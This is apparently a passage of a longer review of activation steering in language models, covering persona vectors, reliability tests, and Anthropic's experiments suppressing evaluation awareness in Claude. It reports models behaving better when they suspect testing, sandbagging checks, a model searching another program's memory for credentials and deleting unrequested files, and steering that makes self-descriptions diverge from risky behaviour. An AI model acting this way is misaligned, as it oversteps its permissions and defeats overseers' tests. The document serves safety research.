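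1. A language model reads the description and writes five instructions that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and 40 questions likely to bring it out. Half of the questions are for making the vector and half for testing it.
2. The target model answers the 20 training questions under each instruction. In the version that *Steer Like the LLM* uses, it gives ten answers each time, or 1,000 with the trait and 1,000 without.
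3. A judge scores the answers. The program discards any that don't match their instruction, such as a kind answer from a model told to be evil.
4. The program averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer and makes a difference-of-means vector from the two groups.

*Shifting the Gradient* instead takes the second group from a neutral instruction to be helpful, so the vector points from ordinary behaviour to the trait.

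The simplest way to suppress a trait is to subtract its vector while the trained model runs. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) tested this by prompting Llama 3.1 8B to show unwanted traits and then steering against them. Suppressing one trait at a time had little effect on the model's abilities but only partly worked, with the score for evil falling from 95 to 59. Suppressing evil, hallucination and sycophancy together lowered their scores further, to 17, 56 and 28, but also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77% to 55%.

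Accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell by only about one point in the same test, so an engineer who checked only MMLU would have missed the problem. A calculation takes many steps, so a small disturbance at each token has more chances to cause a mistake than when the model picks one of four answers.

One remedy is to leave alone the tokens that don't need correcting. Herbster and colleagues measure how far each activation lies along the desired direction, $\rho = h \cdot v$, where $v$ has length one. If $\rho$ is below a threshold $m$, they move the activation to a target value $s$:

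$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,v$$

One method changes an activation only when it is on the wrong side of a threshold. Another reflects such an activation across the threshold, so the worse the activation was, the further it moves. On Llama 3.3 70B with a malicious prompt, both methods increased honesty or compassion about as much as pushing every activation by the same amount, with less repetition and less loss of general ability.

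### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Fine-tuning on flawed data, such as incorrect medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. To prevent this, *Persona Vectors* introduces preventative steering, which adds the vector for the bad trait while the model trains and removes it afterwards.

A simplified example shows why steering towards evil during training could work. Suppose that matching the flawed answers requires activations to move 4 units towards evil. Without steering, training changes the weights until they provide those 4 units, and the finished model keeps them. If the vector already provides the 4 units, training doesn't need to change the weights to provide them. Removing the vector after training then removes the push towards evil.

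The example also suggests that preventative steering could do harm when the data is harmless. No push is needed then, so the weights might have to learn to cancel the vector, which could damage something else. *follow up experiments on preventative steering* tests this on Qwen2.5 7B. In a preliminary check with correct medical answers, the model scored 72.4% on MMLU before fine-tuning, 72.3% after training with the evil vector, and 68.8% after training without it. Both trained versions learned the medical material equally well. The vector did no visible harm here and may have prevented some of the usual damage from fine-tuning, although MMLU also did not detect the damage in the mathematics test.

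Inoculation prompting is meant to do the same thing with words. Developers add an instruction to behave badly to the training examples, so that the model links the bad behaviour to that instruction, and then leave the instruction out after training. The method's weakness is that someone can restore the instruction later. *preventative steering has advantages over inoculation 2* reports that when researchers did this, models trained with a vector were less sycophantic than inoculated ones, though the instruction also affected how capable the models were.

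Mixing ordinary examples into the fine-tuning data may protect better than either method. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares preventative steering with several other defences that a company could use when customers fine-tune its models, and found that this worked best overall when the examples were chosen by how differently a well-behaved and a badly behaved model predict them. It doesn't require access to activations or a guess about which trait will appear.

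### Using vectors to improve training

In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (October 2026), Chen, Vyas and colleagues applied a similar idea to ordinary skills. Fine-tuning often trains a model on answers written in a style unlike its own, so some of the training goes into learning the style. For each training question, they computed the difference between the model's activations on the reference answer and on its own answer. During training, they rotated the activations at a middle layer slightly in that direction. They didn't add the vector at test time.

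Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards raised a small Qwen model's GSM8K accuracy from 58.8% to 62.8% over three runs. In a separate test, random vectors lowered accuracy by about four points, so the vector's direction matters. Putting the vector back after training also made the model worse. Chen and colleagues think the vector supplies the style while the weights learn more about getting the answer right. They found that training had moved the activations almost at right angles to the vector, which supports this explanation.

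The largest gain came when the small model learned from a larger one that writes out long chains of reasoning. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 18% with ordinary training to 33% with the vectors. But ordinary training on the answers of a different model, one that doesn't write out long chains of reasoning, gave about 42%, so choosing a teacher whose style suited the student helped more than adding the vectors. The method did not reliably improve code writing, and the standard choice of layer gave almost no benefit on a Llama model.

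Chen and colleagues also used vectors in reinforcement learning, where a model tries each problem eight times and learns from which attempts succeed. If all eight attempts are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing. To avoid this, they make a vector from the difference between correct and incorrect attempts, measure how far each wrong attempt lies along it, and give slightly more credit to those that look more like correct ones. This raised a Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 81.8% to 84.5%. Strictly speaking, this isn't steering, because the vector is used only to score attempts and doesn't change the activations.

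### Turning a vector into a weight change

Perin and colleagues avoid both training and running costs by writing a persona vector into the weights. They start with a matrix $W$ whose output goes into the residual stream, and a steering vector $s$ scaled to length one. They then replace the matrix with

$$W' = W + \alpha\, s\, r^{\top}$$

where $r$ is a fixed list of numbers. For an input $m$, the new matrix adds $\alpha\,(r \cdot m)\,s$ to the old output. This has the same form as GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen. Perin and colleagues build $r$ from the input directions to which $W$ responds most strongly, and choose the signs so that $r \cdot m$ is positive for the average input. A positive $\alpha$ then strengthens the trait on average, and a negative one weakens it.

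When Perin and colleagues used the weight edit to suppress all three traits in Llama 3.1 8B, each trait score fell below 2 and GSM8K accuracy was 79%, slightly above the original model's. Ordinary steering left the trait scores much higher and cut accuracy to 55%. This comparison probably exaggerates the weight edit's advantage, because they chose each method's settings for strengthening traits and reversed the sign to suppress them. Ordinary steering might have done better with a strength chosen for suppression. But the weight edit also had the better trade-off when they strengthened a trait using the same layer and range of strengths for both methods. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, suppressing the three traits with the weight edit lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 70%.

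An edited model runs at its normal speed in ordinary software, without a hook. But the user can no longer adjust the strength of the steering, and someone who downloads the model may not know it was edited. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the edit. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* tested five models with built-in steering that made them refuse less or answer more briefly. The behaviour survived fine-tuning when the new data didn't contradict it and weakened when it did. Even then, training had undone less than 2% of the change to the weights. A company that fine-tunes such a model could therefore see the behaviour fade in its tests while most of the edit remains.

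## Tests of how reliable steering is

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) measured the effect on each input separately, and its results tempered much of the early optimism about steering.

### One vector, many inputs

They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or trait, and two chat models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each set, they made a vector by contrastive activation addition and tested it on questions that hadn't gone into it. On each test question they recorded the gap between two logits, one for the answer that shows the behaviour and one for the answer that doesn't:

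$$m(\lambda) = z_{+} - z_{-}$$

They did this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the question's steerability. If raising the strength by 1 widens the gap by 1 on one question and narrows it by 0.5 on another, the average slope is 0.25. The vector therefore seems to work, although it has the opposite effect on one of the two questions.

On several of the 40 sets, the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs. That share includes inputs on which steering had only a slight effect, so it doesn't measure how many answers changed. But on some sets the slopes formed two separate clusters, one negative, which is hard to explain as noise around zero.

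The answer letters accounted for part of the variation, although Tan and colleagues had balanced them in the examples. How easily the models could be steered depended on which letter labelled the answer showing the behaviour, and the letter that made steering easier differed from set to set. Balancing the examples changes what goes into the vector, but it can't make the later layers respond to "A" and "B" in the same way.

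They also tested the vectors under new prompts, such as an added instruction to show the behaviour or to avoid it. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly stayed easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation only compares orderings, though, and the effects were weaker on average under the new prompts, particularly for Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a problem because people mostly steer a model to get something it wouldn't normally do.

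### Predicting which vectors will work

Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), so ease of steering probably depends more on the behaviours and their examples than on the model. If so, an engineer might be able to predict whether a vector will work by inspecting the examples.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked at how well the examples agree with one another. Each contrasting pair gives a difference $d_i$, and the steering vector $v$ is their average. Agreement is the average cosine between the two:

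$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v \cdot d_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

Two pairs with the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) give the same average vector, (1, 0), as two pairs with the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). However, the differences' agreement with the average is nearly 1 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. Across 36 sets of questions, steering of Llama 2 7B was more reliable when agreement was higher. Braun suggests that steering fails when no single direction is a good approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

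Another measure is how cleanly the activations with and without the behaviour separate. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divide the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

If the averages are 4 apart and each group has a variance of 2, this signal-to-noise ratio is 16/4, or 4. If each group has a variance of 8, it is 1. The study computed the ratio for 38 sets of questions at different layers of six newer models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Braun's measure of agreement correlated almost as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. Across all the models, the ratio's correlation was still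 0.74 after controlling for the layer, so differences between layers don't fully explain it.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. When the ratio was higher, the vector tended to point closer to that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This fits the explanation that noisy examples give a poor estimate of the direction. But the evidence from real models is correlational and comes only from multiple-choice questions.

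*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because that study measured separation by the size of the difference between the groups, without dividing it by their spread. That measure would give both pairs of groups in the example above the same score, because each pair is 4 apart.

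Good separation also doesn't identify the best direction for a given behaviour. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared several ways of making a vector for Llama 3.1 70B, and the direction that best separated the examples wasn't the one that steered best. Results on AxBench were similar. So the signal-to-noise ratio may help someone decide which behaviours are worth steering, but not which method to use to make the vector.

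### Forecasting from the first few tokens

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the result of steering for a single reply, whereas a measure computed from the examples gives one forecast for a whole behaviour. They generated 1.4 million steered replies from three models with up to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A language model labelled each reply as too weakly steered, successful, or too strongly steered to answer the prompt coherently. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

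As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and the method. A well-chosen strength would do better, but the best strength varied a great deal between concepts. Surface features such as emoji or capital letters were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 7% to 15%. Broader conversational habits, such as asking a clarifying question, had success rates of 13% to 30%.

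The forecast works like this:

1. The program adds the vector and lets the model write up to six tokens.
2. It runs the unsteered model on the same text, so any difference between the two sets of hidden states comes from the steering.
3. It measures those differences at several layers, including how far they point along the steering vector.
4. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses the measurements to predict one of the three outcomes.

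Fan and colleagues scored the classifier with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, counts each outcome equally and has a maximum of 1. For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier scored about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.7 on new ones. The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the useful information. The classifier caught about 90% of the over-steered replies, but it mistook 20% to 37% of the successfully steered replies for under-steered ones.

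These predictions are accurate enough to speed up the search for a good strength. Fan and colleagues tried up to 20 strengths, from highest to lowest predicted success, and stopped at the first that worked. They found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

### Whether the vector changes the intended thing

Even a vector that passes its test every time may have a simpler effect than its name suggests. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.2 1B had to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered "entailment", meaning that the statement follows. It was therefore almost always right about entailments such as "Bob is a friend of Alice" after "Alice is a friend of Bob", but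 always wrong about contradictions such as "Alice is married to Alice" after "Alice is married to Bob".

Yuan and Vlachos made a vector from the difference between successful and failed cases and added it at layer 13 of 16. Accuracy rose from zero to 100% on the kinds of question the model had been getting wrong. The vector does not seem to have repaired the model's logic, though, because adding it on questions the model already answered well lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. The steered model wrongly called 298 of 500 statements contradictions.

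The vector mostly made the model more likely to output one label. Adding a fixed amount to that label's logit gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tests. Adding the vector only at the token where the model writes its verdict had the full effect, while adding it only during the earlier reasoning had none. This matches the tool-call experiments, in which vectors at the last layer worked by making the first token of a name more likely.

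The paper's account of weaker steering is inconsistent, however. According to the text, no strength fixed the contradictions without lowering accuracy on the other questions, but one table lists perfect accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1. The drop to 40.4% came at a strength of 1.5. If the table is right, the model could already tell the two kinds of statement apart, and weak steering towards the neglected label improved its accuracy without repairing its reasoning.

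A simple test for this problem is to swap the answer letters. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured the effects of steering vectors relative to random ones. The average effect was 4.94 with the original letters and about zero with the letters reversed. A vector that carried only the meaning would have had the same effect after the swap, and one that carried only the letter would have had the opposite effect. The average near zero suggests a mixture of meaning and letter, whose effects cancelled out. When the models answered directly instead of by letter, the effect was 5.49, so the vectors carried some of the meaning.

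### What a model says of itself and what it does

Kocielnik and colleagues found a subtler version of the problem in their study of risk-taking. In one task, a model chooses how many cards to turn over before it hits a losing one, and in the other, it pumps up a balloon that may burst. They also gave the models two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks. They counted a vector as working only if its average effect was more than 3.5 standard deviations from that of random vectors, in the intended direction.

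A vector's effect depended on what it was made from. Vectors made from descriptions of a risk-taking or adventurous person changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of 40. Vectors made from the model's own cautious and risky choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires.

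The second group of vectors doesn't seem to capture a general taste for risk either, because they kept only 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues applied them to the other task. A third group, made from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible", changed both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour. But most of their effect on behaviour came from cues such as a preference for larger numbers, and 32% of it remained after the researchers removed those cues from the vectors.

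Because the directions are largely separate, Kocielnik and colleagues could combine a vector for behaviour with a sign-reversed vector for self-description. In 69% to 89% of these combinations, depending on the model, the model's self-description and behaviour moved in opposite directions. A developer or an attacker could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it takes bigger risks, and a questionnaire wouldn't reveal this. The experiments covered only single decisions by models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether this gap would last through a long task.

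### One fixed strength under changing conditions

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses one steering strength for each method on practice data and keeps it throughout the evaluation, because a deployed system can't search for a new strength every time a user phrases a question differently. Each method must then pass three tests: it must control the behaviour on ordinary questions, leave the model's general abilities largely intact, and keep working when the prompt changes.

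The changes include giving the model a role, rewriting the prompt's template, translating the question, and encoding it in Base64, which turns text into an unfamiliar string of characters. The table gives results for contrastive activation addition, measured as the average probability of the target answer on questions about hallucination.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, with a role | Steered, new template | Steered, Base64 |
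| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

Adding a role removed more than half of the gain on the smaller Llama model and about a third on Gemma. But on questions about refusal, it sometimes made steering look stronger. The Base64 effect is large but is probably weak evidence about steering, because models this small may be unable to read the encoded questions, in which case any method would score near 0.5.

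For refusal, Ding and colleagues judged eight combinations of model and method, and all eight failed the first of three gates. Steering raised the probability of the target answer every time, but the gate also requires a high final level and stable results. Where to set those thresholds is a matter of judgement.

The third gate is flawed because it can favor methods that give little control to begin with. It divides the score under the worst change by the score on ordinary questions, and a low ordinary score has less room to fall. The only combination that passed, contrastive activation addition on Gemma 7B, had the lowest ordinary score of the eight, at 0.58, and fell to 0.48. Inference-time intervention on the same model fell from 0.64 to 0.46 and failed. I would trust the individual scores more than the pass-or-fail verdicts.

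### Strength, general ability and several vectors at once

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between control and coherence. They tested four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" Their interventions, which included steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features, often made the text less coherent. Simple prompting gave a better balance between including the intended topic and staying coherent.

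The damage grows when an engineer applies several vectors together, for example to get replies that are formal and in German. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, tested two Llama models on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The unsteered models averaged 70.7%.

| Number of vectors | Accuracy at fixed strengths | Accuracy with trained gates |
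| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 62.3% | 68.1% |
| Two | 41.6% | 63.9% |
| Three | 39.2% | 61.2% |

Random guessing would average roughly 31% on these tests, so two vectors at fixed strengths wiped out most of the models' measurable knowledge.

One reason is that the vectors overlap. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for concise and expert writing, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic writing. Adding two vectors of length one with a cosine of −0.45 gives a push of only 0.55 along each direction, instead of 1. With a cosine of 0.46, the push is 1.46, which may be too strong. The vectors also differ in length, so the longest can dominate the sum. Even vectors that don't overlap can interact in the later layers, as Hewitt's counterexamples show.

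The trained gates address this by adjusting each vector's strength to the current text. For behaviour $a$, with direction $d_a$, the program computes a strength from the hidden state and adds up the results:

$$h' = h + \sum_a (w_a \cdot h + b_a)\,d_a$$

Training changes only $w_a$ and $b_a$. Gurgurov and colleagues train the gates together, with all the vectors active, so that each gate learns to account for the others. They tested 126 language-behaviour pairs on nine models. Their score, out of 100, combines success on both the language and the behaviour with relevance to the question. Gates trained together scored 82.5, compared with 72.4 for prompting, 64.8 for gates trained separately and 49.6 for fixed strengths. ORBIT's own method, which rotates activations instead of adding vectors, scored 48.2.

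The gates had an advantage over prompting because they learned from example replies that showed both the language and the behaviour. However, each new combination needs its own round of training. The fixed strengths may have done badly partly because the program added every vector at every layer.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, instead add each vector once, at the layer where it works best alone. They argue that plain addition can then succeed if the directions are nearly at right angles. When they combined a vector for changing the language with one for brevity, the results varied widely between languages and were generally worse than prompting. This may be because the two directions overlapped slightly in the later layers.

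### The controls a sound study needs

Any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its output, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that a particular direction matters. Researchers usually address this by repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) does this for a vector meant to make Gemma 2 9B explain things by analogy. Random vectors left the overall score at about 3.22, while the real vector raised it to 3.94. Subtracting the vector on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41, as expected if the direction controls the behaviour.

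Random vectors can also change the outcome being measured. In an experiment on steering stories, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a random direction lowered the outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one high strength and by 7.8 at the highest. Compared with no steering, the real vector at the highest strength seemed to raise the outcome by about 26 points when steering up and lower it by about 33 when steering down. Compared with the random direction, it raised the outcome by about 34 points and lowered it by about 25. Without this control, steering would have seemed to work better downwards, when it actually worked better upwards. The experiment used only one random direction, which is too few to show how much such effects vary. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight for each model.

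A model may be more sensitive to some directions than others, so vectors of equal length can disrupt it by different amounts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore adds a stricter control, which matches vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Another control uses vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels. Over 109 combinations of settings, the real vectors changed behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero.

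Shuffling can fail as a control when the examples share a hidden bias. When Yuan and Vlachos shuffled the labels of their successes and failures, the resulting vector still turned every "entailment" into "contradiction". Shuffled vectors can also resemble the real one by chance. Suppose four pairs have identical differences and a researcher flips the sign of each at random. Half of the time, three signs agree and one differs, which leaves a vector half as long as the original and along the same line. *SteerCheck* (2026) measures how much of the original direction remains in such controls.

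Comparing a steering vector with random vectors also can't reveal a label bias. In Yuan and Vlachos's experiment, the random vectors had no effect, so the real vector easily outperformed them. The bias showed up when the real vector was tested on questions the model already answered correctly and compared with a plain change to the label's logit. Tests on unrelated tasks such as trivia would have missed the bias, because their answers don't use the word "contradiction".

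Tests also need prompts that were not used to make the vector or choose its strength, preferably with different wording and answer formats. Finally, the model should write its own replies, whereas Tan, Bhattarai, Ding, Kocielnik and their colleagues all scored fixed answers. Fan and colleagues used written replies, and many of the failures were ones that comparing two logits would have missed, such as an answer to "What is machine learning?" that was mostly emoji.

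## Tests on frontier models by their developers and by governments

Most of the reliability tests used small open-weight models. Normally, only the developer of a leading closed model can steer it. Anthropic has published several experiments in which it steered its Claude models.

### Two early experiments at Anthropic

For about a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a steered version of its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers had found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they clamped it at ten times its normal maximum. Clamping this one feature made the model bring the bridge into answers on almost any subject and describe itself as the bridge when users asked about its physical form. It also left the model of little use for anything else.

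Anthropic's October 2024 study, which found a range of steering strengths that left exam accuracy intact, also tested whether gentler steering could make the same model less biased. The researchers scored the model's answers to questions that invite social stereotypes. Within that range of strengths, steering some features changed the bias scores, and steering one labelled as neutrality and impartiality lowered them for several social categories. But the effects often spread beyond the target. For example, steering a feature labelled as awareness of gender bias also changed the score for age bias.

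### Steering against the suspicion of being tested

Anthropic has since used steering to check its own safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If they can suppress it by steering and rerun the test, any rise in bad behaviour suggests that the first result understated the model's bad behaviour.

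In safety tests before its September 2025 release, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no misaligned responses, but its written reasoning mentioned an evaluation over 80% of the time, according to notes on *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, a 2025 paper by Hua and co-authors. Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic's researchers found that features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, had become more active during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Steering with those features, or with a contrast between fictional and real scenarios, made the model mention tests less often, but different vectors gave contradictory results.

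To check whether such steering gives the right answer, a researcher has to know how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and co-authors built a model whose behavior in real use they already knew. They trained it on documents saying that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a program handles) to its Python code during evaluations but not in real use, then trained it further until it behaved that way. Adding a steering vector made it act during an evaluation as if it were in real use. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the researchers had created the difference between evaluations and real use themselves. Nobody knows in advance how large that difference is in Claude, or whether there is one.

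### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February, describes the method in full. The researchers made four vectors by taking the difference between the model's activations on paired prompts. One pair contrasted an assistant "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with an assistant just having a conversation. Another contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. The other two vectors came from a varied set of prompts by Hua and co-authors, with activations recorded differently for each.

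They then subtracted the chosen vector at every layer at once:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - 0.1\,c\,d_\ell$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the difference between the activations at layer $\ell$, and $c$ is a single number for the whole model, chosen so that a strength of 1 corresponds to the average length of an activation in the middle layer. At strengths above about 0.1, the model produced strange text. Even small pushes at successive layers can build up in the residual stream.

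As controls, the researchers used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

The main test was an automated audit, in which another AI model put Opus through many invented situations and a judge scored the transcripts. Subtracting the testing-versus-conversation vector made Opus mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. The steered model scored worse than the unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but still better than Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from complying with users who wanted to misuse the model and with harmful instructions from the operator. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

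Almost nothing changed in the other tests:

| Test | Result after steering |
| --- | --- |
| Blackmail, sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime | Stayed near zero |
| Helping an operator to mislead users | Stayed near zero |
| Sycophancy | Stayed near zero |
| Practical biology questions | No significant change in accuracy |

Anthropic used the biology questions to check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It also subtracted refusal vectors on these questions, in case the model was holding back on those it classified as dangerous. This made no significant difference either.

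Anthropic offers two explanations for the rise in misuse, and the audits can't distinguish between them. Opus may be more willing to help with harmful requests when it doesn't suspect a test, in which case the ordinary audits are too favourable. Or it may recognise malicious users partly by considering whether a request is a test, as it would in real use. In that case, steering made the model easier to deceive and revealed little about how it behaves with the public.

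It is also somewhat unclear what the successful vector captured. All four vectors were supposed to represent roughly the same thing, but only one had much effect. If each had cleanly removed the suspicion of being tested, their effects should have been more alike.

The results near zero are also hard to interpret, because the steering may not have removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. To check, the researchers used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each reply in the blackmail test and counted the reply as test-aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. Steering almost eliminated open mentions of a test, but by this measure many replies still showed unspoken awareness.

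That measure probably overstates how much awareness remained. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation on 2% of tokens, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, of replies from a model with no awareness. The fall after steering is therefore more informative than the remaining level.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another tool that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The tool also found cases of unspoken test awareness. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, but they became more informative as it went on.

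### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

Claude Mythos Preview is a more capable model that Anthropic released only to selected partners in April. Its *System Card* (2026) reports the same experiment with three new vectors, again at a strength of 0.1. The vectors came from contrasts between an agent that recognises a test and one that doesn't, between monitored and unmonitored outputs, and between behaving differently when observed and when unobserved.

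Subtracting these vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits and reduced mentions of being tested. Even so, the steered model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Cooperation with misuse again changed the most. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

The card is inconsistent about which vectors caused the increase. One passage attributes it to all three, but a later sentence describes the effects of "the other" test-awareness vectors as modest or nonsignificant. That sentence also appears in the Opus 4.6 card, where it makes sense because only one vector had worked.

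Anthropic also used a tool that describes activations in words to measure how often the unsteered model treated a situation as a test. In audit scenarios that didn't openly mention testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts of employees using the model for programming, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs that the model took the work for a test. This suggests that the model rarely mistakes ordinary work for a test, though it might do so more often in real situations with higher stakes.

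A second detector, computed as the difference of means between prompts that mention testing and prompts that don't, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the first. The steering vectors came from similar contrasts, so they may target the model's representation of a test imprecisely.

The steering experiments also used an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic found in the same assessment that the effect of steering with an individual feature often changed during post-training, so these results are weaker evidence about the version that partners received.

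Test awareness has kept rising in later Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. A judge gave 43% of the model's audit transcripts a test-awareness score of 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 is meant to show that the awareness influenced a concrete choice. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The steering experiments on earlier models were meant to estimate this effect, which matters more as the percentage grows.

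### Calm vectors and destructive actions

Anthropic also used steering to investigate why an early version of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions while programming, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete or overwriting another developer's work.

The researchers took real transcripts that contained such an action, cut each one off just before the action, and had the model continue from there many times. They steered the continuations with SAE features, persona vectors, and emotion vectors. They made the emotion vectors from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel a particular emotion.

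Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration, paranoia, or a perfectionist, cautious or analytical character made them less common. The difference seems to come from how often the model stopped to reason before acting, which the positive emotion vectors reduced and the others increased.

Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected. Its researchers suggest a comparison with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act when in a bad mood. By this comparison, a positive vector would push the model to act at once, while a negative one would push it to stop and think, which usually reveals the risks. The vectors represent concepts of emotions and apply to a character in a story as well as to the assistant, so this explanation doesn't require the model to feel anything.

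The same pattern appeared without steering. Just before a destructive action, activations projected more strongly onto the positive emotion vectors, and less strongly onto the negative and careful ones, than before a harmless pause for thought in a similar transcript. This makes the steering result more convincing, because steering alone might have pushed the model into states it never reaches by itself.

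Steering an assistant's mood may therefore also change what it does. A vector that makes a programming assistant sound relaxed might also make it delete the wrong files, and a test of its tone wouldn't reveal that.

Another experiment shows that a feature's label can be misleading. In one transcript, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task and searched for them in places it shouldn't have, including the memory of another running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching, as expected, and the model went about the task by ordinary means. But adding a moderate amount of the feature also reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused.

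In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering led to refusal. Anthropic's researchers think that such features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness, so that moderate steering primes the model to take the action and stronger steering triggers whatever makes it refuse. Someone who tested one direction at one strength could easily conclude that a feature only causes bad behaviour, or only prevents it, when it can do both.

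### The UK government's replication

The conclusions about test awareness depend on the vector about trains and the other controls having little effect.

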